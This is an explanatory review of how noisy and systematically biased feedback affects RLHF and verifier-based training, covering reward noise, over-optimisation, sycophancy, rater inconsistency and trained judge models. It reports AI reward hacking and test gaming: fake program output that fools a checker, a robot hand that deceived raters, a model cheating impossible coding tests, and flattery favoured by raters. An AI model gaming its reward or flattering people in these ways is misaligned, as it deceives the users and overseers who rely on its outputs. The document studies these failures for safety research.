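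Subtracting the average removes any error that affects the whole group equally, such as a judge's harshness about one prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation slows training when the scores are noisy. In the example, noise raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 1.12, so an answer that deserves an advantage of 1 gets about 0.45 on average. The noise does more harm when all the answers in a group are equally good. The group should then have no effect on training, because a perfect judge would give every answer the same score, but a noisy judge gives them different scores, and the division turns these meaningless differences into advantages as large as any other group's.

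### When does noise change the result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how noise affects GRPO when an imperfect checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The checker can make two kinds of error. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. If FPR and FNR are the rates of these errors, a right answer earns a reward with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The difference is

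J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

On average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training shifts probability towards right answers if J is positive and towards wrong answers if J is negative. If J is zero, the probability drifts randomly. In this theory, the size of a positive J affects only the speed of learning, so training with a checker with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps to reach the same point as training with a perfect checker (J = 1).

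When both kinds of error are equally common, J equals 2q − 1. Halving it doubles the number of steps in the main theory but quadruples the number of labels under the square rule. The results differ because the main theory assumes groups so large that luck in sampling cancels out. With small groups, learning also requires enough samples to distinguish the signal from that luck, so the square rule becomes the better guide.

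Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems with checker error rates they set themselves. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. After two passes through the training problems, it solved 20.8% with a perfect checker, 18.6% at J = 0.7, and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, where the checker is slightly worse than chance, it solved only 0.16%.

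The kind of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The formula J/σ may explain this. When only 13% of answers are right, a checker that makes only false negatives rewards few answers, so σ is small and the advantage gap is about 1.6. A checker that makes only false positives rewards most answers, so σ is larger and the gap is about 0.7. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, but these runs stopped well before that.

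The experiments also stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so they support the claim about speed better than the claim that all runs eventually reach the same performance. Even in theory, that second claim fails if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as RLHF often does. The reward and the penalty then balance at a point that depends on J, and a noisier checker leaves the model permanently worse.

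### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Two other papers from 2026 have contradictory titles. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and checked each program with three tests. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a group of 16 answers with probability p (the noise level), making a new random draw each time the model saw the problem. Late in training, the model's average score was 0.890 with no noise, 0.884 at both 10% and 20% noise, 0.870 at 30%, and 0.806 at 40%. At 50% it fell to 0.355, with huge differences between runs. Compared with no noise, the uncertainty range at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

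Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of noise. It multiplies every advantage in the group by −1, so the ranking within a group is always either entirely right or entirely backwards. If a fraction p of groups is reversed, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the true one. Raters who misjudge individual answers instead mix up the order within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of single answers, 10% noise lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed. This comparison rests on only two runs, but noise in single answers is the type that most resembles human inconsistency.

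Zhu and Kang (2026) tested a different kind of noise in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the reference answers. Earlier researchers had used the same data and reported that models learned well even when every label was wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these "wrong" labels were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. After they removed the right labels, the model trained only on wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded for putting its answer in a box.

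They also tested the effect of real human errors. They took a sample of 600 tasks, each asking for a database query that answers a plain-English question, and found and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Algorithms designed to compensate for noise did not reliably help with either kind of error.

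The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, which falls between the result Plesner and colleagues got by reversing groups of answers and the one they got by reversing single answers. The noise percentages also aren't equivalent, because reversing half of all results at random leaves no information about which programs are correct, while replacing half of the reference answers leaves the other half of the problems intact.

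The important difference is whether an error persists. When Plesner and colleagues reversed a group's results, the next pass through the same problem would probably correct the error. But a wrong reference answer causes every correct solution to be rejected on every pass, so J is negative for that problem no matter how good the rest of the data are. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong answers were also mistakes the model already tended to make, so models trained on them received about two and a half times as much reward as models trained on the right answers.

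*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of error separately on a simple arithmetic task. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake program output, and its true score fell almost to zero. The initial error rate did not predict this, because a model can learn to trigger a consistent error but not a random one.

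Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, with some exceptions. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

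Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. This is a problem because one Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on the same mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Either way, if random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones on a test, researchers can learn little from it about the harm from noise.

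### From checkable tasks to human judgement

Nearly all of these experiments start from a task with a known answer and add errors to it. That is the only way to know the true score, but it means the researchers choose what the errors look like. The results therefore show the effect of random errors but leave open whether human errors are random. The database queries, where the errors came from real people, are among the less encouraging cases.

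With that caution, we can compare the two sets of numbers. Raters of chatbot answers (q = 0.84) are wrong 16% of the time, and Plesner and colleagues saw little loss from reversing whole groups at that rate. Raters of research proposals (q = 0.62) are wrong 38% of the time, close to the 40% at which the loss reached 8 points. If human noise did no more harm than these reversals, chatbot answers would be well within the range where noise does little damage, and research proposals would be near its edge.

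Ordinary RLHF can also turn random noise into persistent error, because the reward model learns from a limited number of labels and some of the raters' mistakes don't cancel out. If raters happen to favour the longer answer by mistake in a few dozen similar pairs, the reward model will give such answers too much credit every time it scores one, and reinforcement learning can exploit that error. Having too few noisy labels can therefore teach the model the wrong thing as well as slow its learning, but collecting more labels, even noisy ones, is still the right remedy.

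One study has used real judges on questions whose answers have no simple check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, with language models scoring the answers against rubrics. They measured how closely each judge agreed with three leading models, which also graded the final results. Cheap judges often trained models about as well as expensive ones. Very weak judges could do harm, but agreement with the leading models did not reliably identify the best judge. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, while training Qwen3 8B with itself as the judge left it worse than before training.

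## Which errors remain after averaging?

Averaging only removes errors that differ from one judgement to the next. If a shared mistake leads 55% of raters to prefer the worse of two answers, a majority of 101 raters will pick that answer about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always will. The main objection to blaming noise is that human judgements contain a lot of shared error, and that training amplifies it.

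### Random labels and regular mistakes

The experiments with noisy labels are now part of an argument about AI risk. The argument is that if a network can learn to read digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, biased human ratings should cause no more than a small loss of performance.

The usual answer comes from *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes these errors, so a system that maximises the predicted rating will favour cases that people rate too highly.

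The label-noise experiments do not contradict this. Rolnick and colleagues let the false labels depend on the correct digit but never on the particular image, and they explicitly assumed random rather than adversarial noise. Priebe and colleagues proved their result only for noise that falls evenly on all the wrong categories. Human errors, however, can depend on the content of an answer. Similarly, if somebody labelled every crossed 7 as a 1, a network would learn to classify crossed 7s as 1s, and more images labelled the same way would only make it more confident.

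Reinforcement learning adds a problem that digit recognition doesn't have, because the model being trained also produces the answers being scored. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. Anyone watching from that angle would have made the same mistake, so more raters would not have helped.

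Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximising human ratings would kill the raters, which is a much stronger claim than that the ratings contain systematic errors. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre asks why the results of a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic rather than just slightly worse. Wentworth agrees that a reward can safely be slightly off everywhere. He argues that the danger comes from situations in which human ratings are spectacularly wrong, because strong optimisation will find them.

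Tyre wasn't sure that the problem arises only in unusual situations. At 20, Tyre had tried to maximise pages read per day and drifted towards light books. Tyre also suggested that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might be enough to define happiness on every dimension that matters. Wentworth replied that a model would probably learn the concept, but that training on ratings would teach it to pursue high ratings instead of happiness. Neither had an experiment to settle this. But one can calculate how much quality is lost by selecting answers with an imperfect score.

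### What selection does to an imperfect score

Let an answer's score be X = V + E, where V is its quality and E is the error in the score. Suppose first that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their standard deviations are σV and σE. The average quality of answers with score x is then

E[V | X = x] = x · σV² / (σV² + σE²).

(The E before the bracket means "average", not the error.) If σV = 1 and σE = 2, the fraction is 1/5, so an answer that scores 5 points above average is only 1 point better than average.

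Suppose a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-16 selection). The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √5, or about 2.24, so the winner scores 3.95 on average and has an average quality of 3.95/5 = 0.79. A score with no error would have given a gain in quality of 1.77.

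Averaging more scores reduces only the error that raters don't share. If their errors are independent, averaging four scores for each answer halves σE and raises the gain from 0.79 to 1.25, and averaging sixteen raises it to 1.58. If the raters share all of the error, the gain stays at 0.79. If they share half of its variance, the gain can't exceed 1.02, however many scores are averaged.

In this simple model, stronger selection always improves quality, but slowly. To get a quality gain of 1.77 with the flawed score, the developer would need to pick from roughly 15,000 answers instead of 16. So shared error can remove most of the benefit of selection without making selection harmful. Over-optimisation, where true quality stalls or falls as the score rises, occurs only with a different kind of error.

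Extreme errors may be more common than in a normal distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how best-of-N selection behaves as N grows, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards the limit. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common still, it eventually falls back to the average quality of an answer picked at random.

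When errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that an extremely high score almost always requires high quality as well as a lucky error. When errors are heavy-tailed, one freak error most likely accounts for the whole of an extremely high score, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. The highest-scoring answers are then mostly bad ones whose scores were raised by large errors, and selecting by score can be worse than picking at random. In one of the simulations where selection backfired, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. High average accuracy offers little protection because best-of-64 selection picks an answer from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

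RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty does not prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could give an answer that scores one million once in every 100,000 replies and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 10, but the penalty would stay small as long as the original model also gave such answers now and then. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the answers.

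Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. But their reassuring result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they warn that real errors probably are not.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Errors stop being independent when people like a feature unrelated to quality, because a model can learn to produce that feature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The score ranks the two common answers correctly, but the rare, bad answer scores highest because it has a spurious feature.

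A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 selection raises this to 0.84, because it mostly chooses between the two common answers. Best-of-16 gives 0.76, and best-of-100 only 0.47, because a hundred attempts usually include the bad answer. In a similar example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), quality rose and fell more, from 0.31 to 0.68 and then towards 0.10. With a score that was flawed in another way, quality fell from the start.

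OpenAI found the same pattern with human judges in its 2020 paper on summarisation. As the researchers relaxed the KL penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". In a 2023 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stronger reward model in place of human judges and found over-optimisation with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection (summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

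In these studies, a reward model diverged from the judges it was supposed to imitate. People disliked "pls halp", so they noticed the problem, and better training data could have fixed it. Shared human error is harder to notice because raters would approve of the result.

The damage can be severe when nobody checks for it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions using an imperfect reward, which rose during training. On 320 new questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer, with more citations and legalese, so a client without legal training might well have thought they had improved.

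But over-optimisation does not always happen. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers to choose from for each prompt. Failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. On two sets of mathematics problems with 256 answers each, they found no reliable decline as long as the reward model was given the question as well as the answer. This is good evidence that moderate selection is usually safe on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can teach a model to write answers it would almost never have written before.

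### Flattery

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is the best-measured candidate for a shared error on subjective questions. In HUMAINE, Prolific's study of ordinary users, an LLM judge scored conversations for sycophancy. An answer one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, equivalent to a 57% win rate in an otherwise even contest. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, or a win rate of about 53%.

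Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This can't fully explain it, because weak models lose more often, so their extra sycophancy should have lowered the pooled figure. The adjusted figure is still the better estimate of how much people reward flattery itself.

The study also shows that people reward substance more than sycophancy. The odds ratio for achieving the user's goal was 1.28 after the same adjustment, and longer answers did slightly worse than shorter ones. This is evidence against the view that crowds mostly reward superficial features, although a language model scored both substance and sycophancy.

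An advantage of 3 percentage points is tiny compared with the noise in a single vote, but averaging removes the noise and keeps the advantage. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a standard deviation of flattery adds ln 1.12, or 0.11 points, and a standard deviation of substance adds 0.25. A model trained on these scores will therefore gain more from flattery if it can raise it by 2.2 standard deviations as easily as it can raise substance by one. With the unadjusted figures, which are closer to what a reward model learns from pooled votes, 1.4 standard deviations would be enough.

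Prolific found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic. Its ranking of models barely changed when it removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence. But all models could still have become more flattering together, since that wouldn't change the ranking.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when raters' preference for agreement will lead a reward model to favour agreement over truth, and derives a correction. The corrected model stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF without becoming more sycophantic than it was before training.

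This partly answers Yudkowsky. Researchers can measure and subtract an error that is regular and easy to describe, as Prolific did with flattery. Unidentified errors are more worrying. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that working under the same conditions may bias raters in the same direction, which the usual checks on agreement would miss.

### When people want different things

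Some disagreement would remain even if raters made no mistakes. Suppose 60% of users prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. More votes will measure this split more precisely, but they can't show which style is better for everyone. A reward model trained on the votes will score concise answers higher, and a developer who always picks the higher-scoring answer will give concise answers to all users, including the 40% who prefer detailed ones.

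In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed that an ordinary reward model did worse on questions where tastes can differ. They asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many of ten people would prefer each one. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with a single correct answer, and 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers.

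They then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the votes were unanimous. This raised the correlation to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers, but barely changed it on other prompts. The improvement is modest, and the target was a guess about what other people would like.

HUMAINE provides newer evidence of real differences between groups. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher among Americans than among Britons, and the reverse is true of Claude Opus and the GPT chat models. Other researchers have tried to handle these differences with reward models that predict a range of opinions or adapt to each user. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this assumes each user has a stable preference to adapt to.

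### When people have no settled opinion

Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people had rated from 0 to 100. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical content ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes and another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another.

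These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The more important finding is that inconsistent people leaned in one direction, because averaging would remove non-attitudes if they were purely random.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

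It is less clear that the flipped verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything 95 will look both strict and consistent, so the way the study measures consistency may explain part of the link between the two. Removing annotators will also flip some close votes by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The study does show that a developer's choice of raters to keep can change the result, even when everyone rated the same prompts.

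Harm ratings can depend as much on a prompt's wording as on its content. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, and an equivalent request with different technical wording 0. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. If many people find the same kind of wording less alarming, a reward model will learn to treat it as less harmful, and collecting more ratings of the same prompts will not correct the error.

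### Could shared errors make an unsafe model look safe?

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a case where shared errors could be extremely dangerous. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, examines plans to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. The research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the work.

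Reviewers may miss mistakes in individual results. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice, so the remaining errors are the hardest to find. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, produce more work than people can review, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Researchers may combine even sound results incorrectly. Suppose the next model is thought to have a 50% chance of being unsafe, and ten papers then each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the model is safe. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%, and more papers based on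 the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

Human scientists share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. They were able to correct the mistake because experiments exposed it. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

The argument shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite bad behaviour by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But someone caught those errors, and nobody has measured how often capable reviewers and research agents all miss the same error.

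Jan Leike was more optimistic in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, even though his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He pointed to automated audits, in which one model tries to tempt another into misbehaving and an LLM judge assesses the result. Anthropic's models had improved a lot on these audits during 2025, and fairly simple training had reduced one kind of misbehaviour to almost zero.

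Leike also thinks the task is easier than it sounds, because people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, and they will still be able to read and understand the model's work. If the model has poor research taste, it can try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them many times.

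Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the institute's paper, replied in a comment on the essay that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. A field that relies on one model, or a few similar ones, loses this protection. Pfau added that small judgements run through all research, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Pfau's first point applies directly to Leike's suggestion about replication, since repeating an experiment with the same model reduces random error but may repeat any error the runs share.

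Leike answered that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time, and could adjust their instructions when they found correlated errors. He thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much, but agreed that improving models on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

Other critics doubt the audits. Developers keep changing a model until the misbehaviour they can observe disappears, so it may look safe even if it isn't. This is over-optimisation again, with the audit result as X and real safety as V. Leike, who had himself called the audits "very imperfect", replied that other tests, studies of the models' internal workings and daily use by millions of people also support his view. These sources of evidence are more reassuring if they miss different problems, which is difficult to establish. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's warning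 that a solvable problem is not yet a solved one. It also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem on questions with known answers, using either tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't, or finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. Researchers could then measure how often reviewers and models make the same mistake, and whether a new method of supervision reduces these shared mistakes.

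## Can a model judge better than the people who taught it?

A model trained on noisy judgements can be more accurate than any of the people who made them. Random errors follow no pattern, so a model trained on many judgements mostly learns what they have in common, including any shared errors, and applies it consistently.

The NeurIPS scores that Cortes and Lawrence analysed give a rough idea of how much a model could gain. The part of a score that a paper's reviewers share accounts for 46% of the variance, so a single reviewer's score has a correlation of about 0.68 with it. If this shared part were all quality, a model that predicted it perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with quality. If half of its variance were shared error instead, the model's correlation with quality would be 0.71 and the single reviewer's 0.48. The model would judge better than a single reviewer in both cases,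 although shared error limits how good it can get.

### Models of clinical psychologists

Psychologists tested this idea long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Each psychologist rated 861 patients whose diagnoses were already known. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that person's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to do this, so each formula modelled a psychologist's judgement rather than the illness.

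Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist each one imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of them still beat their psychologist.

A weighted sum has an obvious disadvantage, because it can't represent a rule such as "a high score here matters only if that other score is low". Goldberg's analysis sets this loss against the gain from consistency:

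judge's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G·Re

Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores. Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's formula. G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with the best possible weighted sum, and C measures how well the judge captures patterns that no weighted sum can. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Replacing the psychologist with the formula therefore removed the second term, which lowered accuracy by about 0.05, and set Rs to 1, which raised it by about 0.07.

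Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to correct. The main advantage of a model over a panel is that people don't have to rate every new case.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported a test of whether the formulas had distilled each psychologist's expertise. It compared models of judges with formulas that weighted each cue randomly but in the right direction. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

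| What people predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

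Random weights did about as well as the models of judges, and equal weights did better every time. The judges' weighting of the cues apparently added very little, but they did know which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did.

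Dawes's review includes one published exception, a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios the models used, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat their loan officer. So a model of a judge can do worse than the judge if its inputs are poorly scaled.

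All of these tasks had outcomes that researchers could look up. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a meta-analysis, found that models of judges generally beat the judges, but were more successful when the criterion of accuracy was objective than when it was subjective. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the result to essays and philosophical objections.

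### Five ways an imitator can win

Language models learn from many people at once, which gives them more ways to beat their teachers. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five:

- Noise: a model can learn the average answer, and the error of an average is never larger than the average error.
- Specialisation: people mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects.
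- Interpolation: a model can combine what different people know and answer a question that none of them could.
- Priors: a model may generalise better from the same observations, for example by picking up a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed.
- Tacit knowledge: people can often recognise a persuasive text without being able to say what makes it persuasive. A model that predicts their reactions can be used to search for texts they would find persuasive.

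RLHF relies on the last of these. Cunningham's example is OpenAI's work on summarisation, where people preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

A model can also outperform its teachers by interpolation, which means combining what different people know to judge a case none of them could. Cunningham's formal model treats the answer to a question as a sum of unknown weights, one for each feature of the question. Suppose every essay's score starts at 5. A clear argument adds 2 and an unclear one subtracts 2, while original examples add 1 and stale ones subtract 1. Anna and Ben have both learned that a clear, original essay deserves 8. Anna has also learned that an unclear, original one deserves 4, and Ben that a clear, stale one deserves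 6. Neither knows enough to work out the score of an unclear, stale essay, but a model that has seen both sets of scores can correctly calculate it as 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. This works only if the effects of the features are additive.

How impressive this is depends on what counts as beating people. Cunningham distinguishes four standards: doing better than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best person, and whoever is best on each question. He thinks models can easily meet the first three by reducing noise and combining expertise. Meeting the fourth would require interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge, and in 2023 he found little clear evidence that models had met it.

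### When imitation makes things worse

The same formal model shows when an imitator will do worse than its teachers. If people record only part of what they have observed, the imitator has less information than they do. If they answer questions outside their expertise, it learns a mixture of knowledge and guesswork. Suppose Anna and Ben each score every kind of essay, guessing where they have no experience. Cunningham conjectures that the imitator would then learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than Anna on the essays she knows about, and worse than Ben on his.

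This second condition matters for preference data. People choose what to write about on the internet, so someone who writes a page on beetles probably knows something about them. Paid raters judge whatever a developer sends them, whether or not they know the subject. Cunningham makes the related point that models trained on answers written by paid non-experts may become worse at using specialists' niche knowledge. A developer can reduce the problem by sending questions to people who know the subject.

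A model may also have learned more than its answers show. Suppose it has learned a cycle in astronomical records that astronomers haven't noticed. Asked where Venus will be in June, it might still give the accepted theory's prediction, because an astronomer would. It might predict better if asked to continue a log of observations. A judge trained to predict expert ratings could have the same problem, because its training rewards matching the expert's rating even where the model has detected the expert's mistake.

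Finally, it is hard to tell whether a model judges better than the experts who taught it when their judgements are also used to grade it. A model that correctly rejects an argument the experts overrated will lose marks for it.

### A judge of philosophical arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports the most direct attempt to train a judge on hard conceptual questions. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, to predict expert ratings of a few hundred critiques from LMCA, then tested it on other critiques. LMCA is the main dataset in Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index.

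Judges of this kind usually reason at length before giving a score, and researchers average several attempts because the score varies. This model instead gave its rating immediately, as a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which gives the same result every time. Skipping the reasoning also made training easier, because experts had rated the critiques but mostly hadn't explained their ratings, so there were few human explanations to imitate.

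The model was trained to match a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. This penalised small errors much less than large ones, which makes sense when the ratings are uncertain. If the target had been only the average, the model could have matched it in odd ways, such as splitting the probability between two extreme ratings to express a middling one.

Skipping the reasoning made Qwen only slightly worse at ranking critiques. Ranking error is a weighted measure of how often a model puts two critiques in the wrong order. Before training, Qwen's error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, the error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

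The researchers then split the data into training and test critiques in five ways and trained a separate model on each split, going through the training data three times. All five models beat the untrained model on their test critiques. On average, training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which was allowed to reason and had three attempts. The trained models often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

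Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques, especially ones written by models. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained Qwen rated them 0.72 on average, and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It rated only 10% of the 42 equally bad human-written critiques that high. After training, it rated none of the critiques in either group 0.9 or higher.

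Qwen may have judged other models so generously because it favoured fluent, confident prose. If so, training might only have taught it to discount that style. Another possible explanation is that the dataset contained unusually deceptive examples, because judge models had filtered the model-written critiques. That filtering was fairly weak, though, and did not target Qwen in particular.

The researchers had the critiques paraphrased to test whether the trained models had only learned to recognise a style. The models kept their advantage, and their ratings of the paraphrases were very close to those of the originals. This rules out simple memorisation of wording, but the models could still be relying on cues that survive paraphrasing, such as a certain kind of claim that weak critiques tend to make. The untrained model's ratings were almost as stable, so stability alone is poor evidence of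 understanding.

Mandarin translations gave a less clear result, because on two of the five splits the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Longer training seems to have helped. On one split, the researchers went through the data twelve times instead of three:

| Test error on one split | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

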